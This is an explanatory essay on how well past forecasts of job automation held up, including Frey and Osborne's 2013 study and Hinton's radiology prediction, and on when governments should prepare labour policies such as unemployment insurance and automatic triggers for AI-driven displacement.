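Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, started with the 70 occupations they felt most sure about. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read a description of each job and judged whether the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do every task in it, given enough data. They labelled 37 of the 70 as fully automatable.

They expected three kinds of work to remain difficult for machines for another decade or two. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, scores occupations on hundreds of characteristics, and they chose nine to represent these obstacles:

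| Obstacle | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It combined an occupation's nine scores into a single number, f, and converted that into a probability:

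P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to all 702 occupations, including the original 70. The probability of automation it produced sometimes contradicted the original label. Surveyors, for example, had the label "automatable" but a probability of only 0.38. Occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 accounted for 47% of all jobs. Another 19% of jobs were at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

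Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the classifier ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but it is not evidence that they were correct.

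Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, give reasons to doubt these predictions. Accountants and auditors were labelled "automatable", although their work includes interviewing staff and giving advice. The predictions also relied on the assumption that enough data would be available, but finding the information is a large part of many professional jobs. Occupations that needed more dexterity tended to have higher probabilities of automation, although dexterity should have made them lower.

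The headline figure also depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland calculate that a cut-off of 0.5 would have put 64% of jobs at high risk, and a cut-off of 0.9 only 31%. Drivers of light trucks and delivery vans, another occupation labelled "automatable", scored 0.69, just missing the high-risk group.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later allowed for differences between people in the same occupation and estimated that only 10% of American jobs were at high risk. Frey told the New Statesman that the OECD had not published enough data to show that these differences explained its lower figure.

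### What the study claimed and what people took it to claim

Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could take over the high-risk jobs within "perhaps a decade or two", which means by 2023 or 2033. They also wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that might appear.

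Many readers missed the difference. ITIF's *Oops*, an article from a technology think tank, says the study estimated that technology would probably eliminate 47% of American jobs. An article published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it forecast a 47% decline in total jobs over 20 years. The New Statesman reports that President Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England adopted the study's method, and that a designer of Finland's basic income trial cited it.

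The authors were partly to blame, because elsewhere in the paper they argued that truck driving and legal writing "will soon be automated", and that computers would probably replace workers in the high-probability occupations "relatively soon". Even so, it would be fairer to judge the study by whether the occupations with high scores have done worse than the others, and not by whether 47% of jobs have disappeared.

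### How the high-risk occupations have done

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7% in high-risk occupations and about 11% in the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The full range of probabilities predicted growth better than this two-way split. On average, an occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0.

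But economists already had a simpler method of sorting jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. Once Coelli and Borland took these categories into account, the scores made no detectable difference. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1%, and each of the other three categories grew by 11–12%. The categories explained 8% of the variation in growth between occupations, compared with 2% for the scores, so neither was much use for predicting what would happen to a particular job.

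The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) tests the organisation's own risk scores in 21 countries. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. Total employment did not grow more slowly in countries with riskier jobs. The scores were therefore somewhat useful for ranking occupations, although the riskiest occupation, food preparation assistants, grew faster than any other except computing professionals.

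The newest test, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), which looked at employment between 2019 and 2024. It combined the 2013 scores with a Microsoft study that used 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to rank occupations by how much of their work AI could help with or do.

| Group of occupations | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
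|---|---|
| High risk in 2013 | −3% |
| Moderate risk in 2013 | −6% |
| Low risk in 2013 | +8% |
| Most suited to AI | +4% |
| Least suited to AI | −1% |

The low-risk occupations did best, in line with the 2013 scores, but the jobs most suited to AI also grew. This evidence is limited because the first three rows cover only 70 of the 702 occupations and weight them equally, regardless of how many people work in each. The number of people working as models, a high-risk occupation, rose by 131%, and leaving them out would change the high-risk average from −3% to about −6%. The period also includes the pandemic and ends before AI agents could work alone for hours.

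Telemarketers were one of the study's successes. It gave them a 0.99 probability of automation, and their number fell by 51% between 2019 and 2024. But their number had also fallen by 51% between 2008 and 2018, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes mostly to do-not-call lists and caller ID. Extending that earlier trend would have led to the same prediction.

The clearest failure was the prediction for industrial truck and tractor operators, who drive forklifts and similar vehicles. Their probability of automation was 0.93, but their employment grew by 28%. These percentages amount to roughly 180,000 more forklift drivers and 70,000 fewer telemarketers, based on the Bureau's 2019 counts.

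Other writers' examples have been no more accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected 27 occupations that influential works on automation had used as examples. Employment in them grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all jobs. The Bureau projected that office and administrative support, most of which had high scores in 2013, would shrink very slowly, losing 3.9% of its jobs between 2024 and 2034.

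### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though according to The New Republic he added that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites an American Medical Association count of 37,068 radiologists who worked mainly in patient care in 2019. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026, 7,469 vacancies were advertised, and a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days.

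Pay and vacancies are better evidence of demand for radiologists than the number of radiologists is. The supply of American radiologists is restricted, so demand could fall a good deal before their number did. Rising pay and unfilled posts suggest that demand has risen.

Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was much closer to correct. Many studies have found that AI interprets certain kinds of images at least as well as radiologists. But radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the main American public health insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster.

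The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton now says he thought too narrowly about image analysis and was wrong about the speed of change, but not its direction. He may yet be right about the direction, but following his advice would have been harmful, since radiologists take five or six years to train and there are already too few of them. A young doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

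### Truck drivers and the opposite mistake

In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers could not take over. They pointed out that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules for it. Six years later, as Frey and Osborne recount, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Levy and Murnane were right that the rules would be hard to write down, but machine learning removed the need to write them all.

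Later writers made the opposite mistake and assumed that jobs would disappear soon after the technology arrived. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.80 million heavy-truck drivers in 2008 and 2.03 million in 2019, and expected slightly more in 2029. Some estimates put three million jobs at risk, but that figure also includes delivery van drivers. Even some heavy trucks, such as cement mixers, don't drive the long motorway routes that suit a computer best. Predictions that these jobs would disappear soon were wrong, but the 2013 forecast extends to 2033, which is still seven years away.

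Frey and Osborne also made Levy and Murnane's mistake of underestimating machines, in the occupations they considered safest. Because creative work seemed hard to automate, they gave writers and software developers a 0.04 probability of automation, and mathematicians 0.05. AI has since become very good at parts of all three jobs. Broady and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as those written by humans. In another study, language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. Frey and Osborne therefore underestimated automation in offices, although they had overestimated it in warehouses.

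### Why the next warning might fail too

Earlier warnings of mass unemployment failed, but that alone is a weak argument against today's, since a warning can be wrong five times and right the sixth. The argument is much stronger if it includes the reasons they failed. From Wiener to Rifkin, forecasters often understood the machines well, but they overestimated how quickly employers would adopt them and overlooked the extra demand and new kinds of work that came with them. Radiology suggests that the same forces still operate with AI.

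Forecasters have also claimed before that this time is different. Leontief said so about electronics, and Frey and Osborne argued in 2013 that computers with enough data could already do almost any task not blocked by the three obstacles they identified. Anyone who now says AI is different needs better evidence than these forecasters had.

One objection is that the record contains very few independent cases, perhaps only two. The previous section described five warnings of lasting mass unemployment, all from the United States or Britain. Wiener and the Triple Revolution committee worried about much the same machines, and the long postwar boom proved both wrong. The other three warnings were about computers and came within 17 years of one another.

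Policy explains little of why the predicted job losses did not happen. Fear of automation helped to bring about retraining programmes and a national commission in the 1960s, but the retraining plans were far too small to account for the millions of jobs that private employers added later in the decade. The tax cut of the time was large enough to matter, but it worked by increasing demand, which would have done little for workers if machines had made them unnecessary. Neither country adopted a guaranteed income. Policy could, however, have more influence on what happens next.

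The most serious objection is that no earlier machine could do most mental work. If every major wave of automation had a 30% chance of causing mass unemployment, the chance of five failed warnings in a row would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the record counts against that estimate. But the warnings would have failed whether people will always find other work or will find it only as long as machines leave them enough to do, so the record can't show which is true.

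This objection applies only to AI that can do nearly everything. Today's models make mistakes that people have to find and correct, so the history of partial automation remains relevant. It becomes less relevant as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

### How the comparison class changes the odds

To turn the record into a probability, a forecaster has to choose a comparison class, the set of past cases that AI most resembles. Suppose an event has not happened in n trials, and that every possible rate was equally likely at the start. The chance that it happens at least once in the next m trials is then

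m / (n + m + 1).

The event here is mass unemployment caused mainly by machines.

| Comparison class | Trials without the event | Chance it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of lasting mass unemployment, 1949–95 | 5 | 14% for the next warning |
| The same warnings, treated as two independent tests | 2 | 25% for the next warning |
| Years since 1930 | 96 | 9% in the next ten years |
| Years since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 67% in the next ten years |
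| Machines that can do nearly all mental work | 0 | 50% for the first one |

The same formula gives anything from 9% to 67%. The result also depends on how the cases are scored. Mass unemployment did follow the British warning of 1978, though mostly because of a recession, and counting that warning as correct would raise the 14% to 29%.

The two highest figures rest on four years of data or none, so they come almost entirely from the starting assumption that every rate was equally likely. They are therefore not evidence that mass unemployment is likely. The 96 years since 1930 provide more data, but neighbouring years are not independent, and for nearly all of that period machines could do far less than AI can now.

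A steep decline is more likely in a single occupation than in total employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018, while total employment in them grew by 17%. About 15% of the occupations, with 9% of the jobs, shrank by at least a quarter per decade. A forecaster could therefore start with a 15% chance of a decline that steep for an occupation chosen at random, and raise it if the work is routine. Because an occupation can collapse without any general loss of jobs, the failure of warnings about mass unemployment is no reason to dismiss a warning about one occupation, such as bookkeeping.

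For the whole economy, the figure of 9% per decade is a reasonable starting point as long as there is plenty of work AI can't do. It doesn't help predict the effects of AI that can do nearly all work. An estimate for that case has to come from economic models of full automation, which give conflicting results, and from direct evidence of which tasks still need a person.

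## Why policy timing depends on an uncertain date

Governments can prepare for large-scale displacement too early or too late. In 1964 the Triple Revolution committee wanted a guaranteed income for people whose jobs computers would take. If Congress had agreed, the payments would have started as private employers were adding 9 million jobs.

Early help can also go to the wrong people. A government that trusted Frey and Osborne's scores in 2013 might have paid forklift drivers to retrain as software developers. Forklift jobs have since grown, while employers have cut back on hiring young people for AI-exposed office work. Other policies can protect jobs that won't last. Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme subsidises the pay of workers whose employers cut their hours, and AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits it with helping Germany avoid a rise in unemployment during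 the 2008 crisis. The subsidy suited that slump because customers eventually came back. If AI had taken over the work, the same subsidy would have paid people to wait for jobs that weren't returning.

The usual example of acting too late is the "China shock", in which competition from Chinese imports eliminated 1.5–2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that much of the policy discussion took place only after the damage had become entrenched. Employment in the affected places later recovered, but almost entirely because new people took jobs there. Few of the workers who had lost their jobs benefited, and by then help for them was years overdue.

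### Lead time

Lead time is the time between deciding on a policy and having it work. American unemployment insurance in 2020 shows how long it can be, even for a programme that has existed since the 1930s. New claims rose from under 300,000 a week in mid-March to about six million by early April. Congress agreed on extra benefits before the end of March, so legislation caused very little of the delay.

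The states then had to pay the benefits, many using software written decades earlier. Replacing a fixed share of each worker's lost wages would have been fairer, but the state systems could not quickly calculate that, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that more than two-thirds of eligible workers could collect more than they had earned at work. Self-employed people, whom the system had never covered, needed a new programme. The Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits at $100–135 billion.

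AI is unlikely to overload the system in the same way. If it displaced 15 million people over two years, they would file about 144,000 claims a week on top of the usual 200,000 or so, which the states could probably process. The harder problems would be who qualifies and for how long. Benefits usually replace about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, and Senator Coons (2025) notes that more than one in three recipients already use them up before finding a job. According to NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, most jobless people aren't eligible. To change those rules, Congress or the 50 states would have to pass new laws, and each state would then have to update its software.

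### A rule for when to prepare

A simple calculation shows how likely displacement has to be before preparation is worth paying for. Let p be the probability that large-scale displacement starts in any given year. Keeping the country ready costs c a year. If displacement starts when the country isn't ready, the harm is D a year for the L years it takes to build the missing systems.

A government that goes without readiness for one more year saves c. It also runs a risk p of a loss of L × D. Being ready is therefore worth the money when p × L × D is greater than c, or

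p > c / (L × D).

Suppose keeping a support system ready costs $2 billion a year, and building one takes three years. Suppose also that being unready costs $100 billion a year, which is $20,000 for each of five million people. Being caught unready would then cost $300 billion over the three years of building, so readiness is worth its cost if the chance of large-scale job loss starting in a given year is above 2/300, or about 0.7%.

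| Case | c | D | L | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit systems kept ready | $2 billion | $100 billion | 3 years | 0.7% a year |
| The same, plus two years to notice the problem | $2 billion | $100 billion | 5 years | 0.4% a year |
| The same as the first row, but readiness prevents only a quarter of the harm | $2 billion | $25 billion | 3 years | 2.7% a year |
| A full basic income, paid from now on | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 3 years | 33% a year |

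The historical starting point of 9% per decade is about 0.9% a year, which is enough to justify the first two rows but not the third. Few forecasts would justify the fourth. Someone who gave Amodei's prediction of 10–20% unemployment an even chance of coming true by May 2030 would put p at about 18% a year, well below the 33% that row requires.

The $1 trillion is a round number, and real schemes cost more. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for each person would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. But the threshold is 1/L whenever c and D are equal, whatever their size.

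People with very different timelines can therefore agree on cheap preparation. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 may put p at 10%, and one who expects it in 2050 may put it at 1%, but both estimates are above the 0.7% threshold. Their disagreement can matter for expensive measures, where the threshold falls between their estimates or above both.

### What the rule leaves out

D is the hardest number to estimate. It should include only the harm that readiness would prevent, and nobody knows how much of a displaced worker's loss a better benefit system can offset. D also depends on how far AI progresses. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, or about 170,000 people, so D would be close to zero.

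The rule also leaves out the benefits of readiness that are unrelated to AI. Suppose better benefit systems would save $20 billion in each recession. With a 15% chance of a recession starting in any year, the savings would average $3 billion a year, which covers the $2 billion cost even if AI never displaces anyone. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* makes a similar case for strengthening support now for people who lose a job for any reason.

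Preparation also takes time. This delay hardly changes the threshold for cheap measures, but it matters a great deal for a basic income. If the government had to pay the full $1 trillion a year while it was still building the system, each year of early spending would make the country ready at most one year sooner, which is worth no more than it cost. Starting early would then not be justified at any value of p. However, a register of every adult and a tested way of paying them would cost very little compared with the payments, so a government could build those now and decide about the payments later.

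If a tax or rule meant to protect workers slows down useful technology, c should include the lost benefits, which may be far larger than the programme's own spending.

### What a government can learn by waiting

The rule treats c as a yearly cost that a government can stop paying. When most of the money is spent at the start and can't be recovered, waiting has extra value because the government may learn in the meantime that the project would be a mistake.

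Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on colleges that train people for one occupation. There is an even chance that demand for the occupation will hold up, which would make the colleges worth $24 billion. Otherwise they are worth nothing. Building now has an expected gain of 0.5 × 24 − 10, or $2 billion. Suppose also that waiting a year would show whether demand will hold up, but would cost $3 billion in lost benefits if it does. The government would then build only in the good case, for an expected gain of 0.5 × (24 − 3 − 10), or $5.5 billion. Waiting is better, even though building now is also profitable on average.

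If the government learns nothing during the year, waiting becomes the worse choice. It faces the same gamble with smaller benefits, and its expected gain falls to $0.5 billion. Waiting is therefore valuable only if useful evidence arrives in time, and employment data may not provide it. If AI reduced employment in the most exposed jobs by two percentage points a year, researchers would need more than four years to detect the effect reliably.

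Harm to workers can be irreversible too. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that men who lose jobs they have held for a long time are much more likely to die in the following year, and that some of the effect persists for at least two decades. A government that waits for better evidence may avoid wasting money, but some of the people it fails to help in the meantime will never recover what they lost.

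### Which measures can wait

Better data should come first, because it is cheap and makes every later decision easier. Suppose new surveys cost $100 million a year and let the government notice displacement one year sooner. If each unready year costs $100 billion, the surveys are worth having when p is above 0.1%. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that a senator from each party is pushing for better data. People who expect AI to change tasks more than the number of jobs have as much reason to support this as those who expect mass unemployment, since the data could show which group is right.

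Improvements to unemployment insurance also have a low threshold, because the programme already exists and officials don't have to decide whether AI caused a particular layoff. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that longer benefits reduce the urgency of looking for work. But they also cite research finding that benefits should replace more of a worker's wage when jobs are scarce, which supports making benefits more generous only when they are needed.

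Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. Under the American Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, workers aged 50 or over who lost a job to foreign trade could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A bookkeeper who went from $48,000 to $40,000 a year would have received $4,000 a year. AI Frontiers reports that the scheme raised the probability of employment by an estimated 8–17% and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit spending. Congress let the programme lapse, and it excludes anyone who lost a job after June 2022.

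That evidence comes from a small group of older workers in an economy with plenty of jobs. Wage insurance does nothing for people who can't find any work, so it would be more useful if displaced workers moved to lower-paid jobs than if jobs ran out. Dynan and colleagues suggest reviving a modernised form of trade assistance on a limited scale, which would let the government expand it more quickly if it later had to.

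Retraining is harder to time because the government must guess which skills employers will want. General programmes have a mixed record, but programmes that train people for particular local industries, screen applicants and help them with practical problems have produced large and lasting gains in earnings. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth of what the average advanced country spends on training and employment services. In the fast transition in Levy Yeyati's model, people left the labour force because there were too few retraining places. The government could therefore expand capacity early by hiring advisers and signing agreements with colleges and employers, then choose the courses when people need them.

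Lowering the retirement age would free some jobs for younger people, and Dynan and colleagues include it among the options for a permanent shortage of work. It should probably wait, because a government that lowered the age based on a mistaken forecast would struggle to raise it again. The United States has spent decades raising the age for full Social Security benefits from 65 to 67.

Governments could in principle wait until AI profits appear before raising taxes on capital. A consumption tax, for example, can reach those profits after investors have earned them but before they spend them. The case for taxing computing power early is weaker if the tax is meant to support displaced workers, because the revenue isn't needed until there are many of them. Raising either tax early could discourage investment or move it abroad.

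But the owners of AI companies may become powerful enough to block taxes later, and Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for proof could close off some options. Delay also makes public ownership more expensive, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect high profits. A government that waits until everyone agrees AI will be enormously profitable will pay a price that already reflects those profits. Shares bought earlier would be worth most in the cases where income had shifted furthest from workers to owners. They could also lose money, so Dynan and colleagues discuss starting with modest purchases.

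### What economists expected of six policies

Karger and colleagues asked their survey participants to estimate what each of six policies would do on its own. The table gives the median economist's estimate for labour force participation in 2030 and the share of economists who supported each policy.

| Policy | What it would do | Effect on participation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | Up to $25,000 a year for two years for workers displaced from high-risk industries | +0.5 points, or +1 with rapid AI progress | 71.8% |
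| Modernised unemployment insurance | 75% of former salary for up to 18 months for workers displaced by automation | none | 62.3% |
| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult | −2 points | 37.4% |
| Compute tax | $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI users of electricity, paid out to consumers | none | 30.5% |
| Job guarantee | A federal job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one | +1 to +2 points | 13.7% |

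They also asked about a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend 0.4% of GDP a year to speed up AI research and infrastructure. The median economist expected it to raise annual growth by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, more than any other policy they asked about, but not to change labor force participation.

One percentage point of labour force participation is about 2.76 million people. If retraining support kept that many people in the labour force and each received the full amount for two years, it would cost $138 billion. The true cost would be higher, because the programme would also pay for people who would have stayed anyway. Several economists doubted that retraining could keep up if AI progressed rapidly.

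The economists' support for policies had little to do with the effects they predicted. Most favoured better unemployment insurance, although the median economist expected it to have no effect on participation or growth, and some described it as a way to stabilise society. Their support is reasonable because unemployment insurance is meant to replace lost income. But 56.8% opposed the job guarantee, the policy expected to raise participation the most. The general public took a very different view, with 57.1% favouring a job guarantee and 47.9% a basic income.

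None of the groups thought any of these policies was likely to be in force by the end of 2026. The median economist gave retraining support a 10% chance and the basic income less than 1%. Many participants expected rapid AI progress to make such policies more likely, so they were in effect predicting that the government would wait for visible damage before acting. Karger and colleagues asked economists whether they supported the policies without specifying how fast AI would progress, so the answers don't show which policies economists would adopt now and which they would keep for later.

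### Triggers

A trigger is a rule that starts a policy automatically when a published indicator crosses a set level. Congress can agree on the rule while the date of displacement is still unknown, and doesn't need to vote again. A trigger removes the delay in passing a law but can't shorten the time needed to build a system, so it works only for programmes that are ready to run.

The United States already has one. Its Extended Benefits programme gives unemployed people 13 more weeks of support, or up to 20 in some states when unemployment is very high. People's Policy Project (2021) sets out the two main tests that a state can meet:

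| Test | Level required | Increase required |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, using the insured unemployment rate over 13 weeks | at least 5% | at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the two previous years |
| Optional, using the total unemployment rate over three months | at least 6.5% | at least 110% of the same months in either of the two previous years |

The insured rate is the share of workers covered by the programme who are receiving regular benefits. It can fall because people have used up their benefits without finding work. Extended Benefits ended in Arkansas on 17 October 2020. In early December, the Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47* (2020) put the state's insured rate at only 2.6%, but its total unemployment rate was 7.0%, almost twice the level of a year earlier and high enough to meet the optional test.

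*Extended Benefit Triggers*, an older evaluation of the programme, likewise found that tests based on total unemployment reach substantially more of the people who have run out of regular benefits. It also found that the required increase in unemployment over previous years strongly affects how many people get help.

That requirement is a particular problem if AI displaces workers. If displacement raised unemployment from 4% by a quarter of a point each year, the rate would reach 6.5% after ten years. That is only 108% of the level two years earlier, so the optional test would fail, and it would keep failing as long as the rise stayed that slow. If unemployment instead jumped to 8% and stayed there, the benefits would start but then stop about two years later, because the rate would no longer be higher than it was two years earlier. Congress had to let states look back three years instead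 of two when unemployment stayed high after the 2008 crisis.

Displaced workers who stop looking for a job would also delay the trigger. The table shows how many jobs would have to disappear before national unemployment reached each level, based on October's figures of 7.1 million unemployed people in a labour force of 170.7 million.

| Unemployment rate | Jobs lost if everyone keeps looking | Jobs lost if half stop looking |
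|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 2.3 million | 4.3 million |
| 6.5% | 4.0 million | 7.5 million |
| 8.5% | 7.4 million | 13.7 million |

Graduates who are never hired have usually not worked long enough to claim benefits, so the insured unemployment rate does not count them. AI could also displace office workers across the country, so unemployment might rise a little in every state without reaching the required level in any of them.

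A bill summarised by Senator Bennet (2025) would make the trigger more sensitive. It would start Extended Benefits at 5.5% unemployment, in the state or nationally, or if the national rate rose half a point above its lowest three-month average of the past year. A similar half-point test wrongly signalled a recession in the summer of 2024. A false alarm would not be very expensive, since only people who had used up their regular benefits could claim. But the half-point test would still miss a rise of a quarter of a point a year.

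The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* addresses part of this problem by ending extra benefits only if unemployment fell and the share of people of prime working age with jobs had also risen by 0.2 percentage points in three months. Benefits would continue if unemployment fell because people had given up looking for work. Using the same employment measure to start benefits would make the trigger better suited to AI, because it would cover people who had left the labour force. Retirement would not distort the measure much, since it leaves out older people.

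Dynan and colleagues also suggest triggers for other policies. For example, the government would buy stocks if the share of national income going to owners of capital rose above a set level. Neither that trigger nor an employment trigger requires proof that AI caused the change, so policy would not have to wait for economists to agree on the cause, which might take years.

### The call to act now

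On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published an open letter warning that AI might transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and in far less time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the letter's organisers as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Within two days the letter had almost 2,000 signatures.

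The letter asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it toward complementing people. It names no policies, and Axios (2026) attributes its broad support to that vagueness. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. Lichtenberg read the letter as an admission that the profession can't see what is coming. That reading is compatible with the letter's demand for action, because under the timing rule a government can have good reason to prepare without knowing the date.

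John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and blamed those who had steered nuclear power for destroying it. Economists also disagreed about whether AI would reduce employment. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* survey from the previous month in which eight of 16 leading economists expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected a net loss and three expected a net gain.

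Cochrane's argument is much stronger against steering the technology than against preparing to support workers. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the letter, wants to redirect research away from AGI because he sees it as a plan to displace people from meaningful work. If he is wrong, society could lose valuable inventions and never find out what they were. A better unemployment system would not interfere with the technology, and it would help in the next recession even if AI displaced nobody. The letter calls for acting now on both, but it is possible to agree about benefit systems and disagree about research.

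Dynan and colleagues make a more moderate case for waiting, arguing that a government can aim its help at the right people once it knows what AI has done. That is a good reason to delay choosing retraining courses or tax rates, but not to delay repairing systems that any displaced worker would need. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

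### Bills and company proposals in late 2026

Members of Congress have proposed a series of bills, many of which would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Training is popular, but more than any other kind of help, it requires the government to know which jobs will survive.

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act fits the timing rule better. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes the draft, which he released on 23 October. It would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers, and create an allowance for jobseekers who don't qualify, including gig workers. People displaced by AI could also receive "Transition Wages" while they retrain. An accompanying tax on data centres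 would help pay for the assistance.

Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. If half of displaced workers stopped looking for jobs, AI would have to eliminate 13.7 million jobs before unemployment reached that rate, almost as many as Goldman Sachs expects it to displace in a decade. The wider coverage and the jobseeker's allowance would not depend on the unemployment rate, so they may matter more. Transition Wages have a different weakness, because someone would have to decide which workers AI had displaced.

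Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced a bill in September that would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Jason Goldman, a former White House official who supports the bill, says that policy on internet platforms came years after the consequences. Such a fund could collect money before anyone knew who would need it, and pay for other public services if few people needed it.

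Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger and less reversible step in June. Under his bill, AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving the government a 50% stake (Roll Call, 2026). A sovereign wealth fund would pay dividends to the public and spend on services such as health care. The dividends would automatically rise or fall with AI's profitability. But if the government took half of these companies based on a forecast, it could not easily undo the effect on investors, who would wonder which industry might be next. Roll Call reported that the bill was unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress.

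Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (2025) groups policy ideas by how disruptive AI turns out to be. It lists training grants as useful in nearly any case, taxes on computing or AI output for moderate disruption, and sovereign wealth funds for the fastest changes. The order is sensible, but a company that expects to pay such taxes also has an interest in delaying them. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has gone further in public. Dynan and colleagues quote his argument that billionaires should support a well-designed progressive tax because otherwise a mob will design a bad one.

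### Students are already deciding

Students can't wait for better evidence, because they have to choose a subject years before they look for a job. Many are turning away from computing, and enrolment in American computing courses has fallen.

Some of these students may be reacting more to the current job market than to forecasts, since firms are already hiring fewer young people into AI-exposed occupations. But a student who enrolled in 2026 will usually graduate in 2030, so even a decision based on today's vacancies is a forecast about the next four years. If AI replaces most junior programmers by then, those who chose another subject will have avoided a serious mistake. If it doesn't, employers could face a shortage of programmers that takes another four years to correct, as hospitals would have run short of radiologists if young doctors had followed Hinton's advice.
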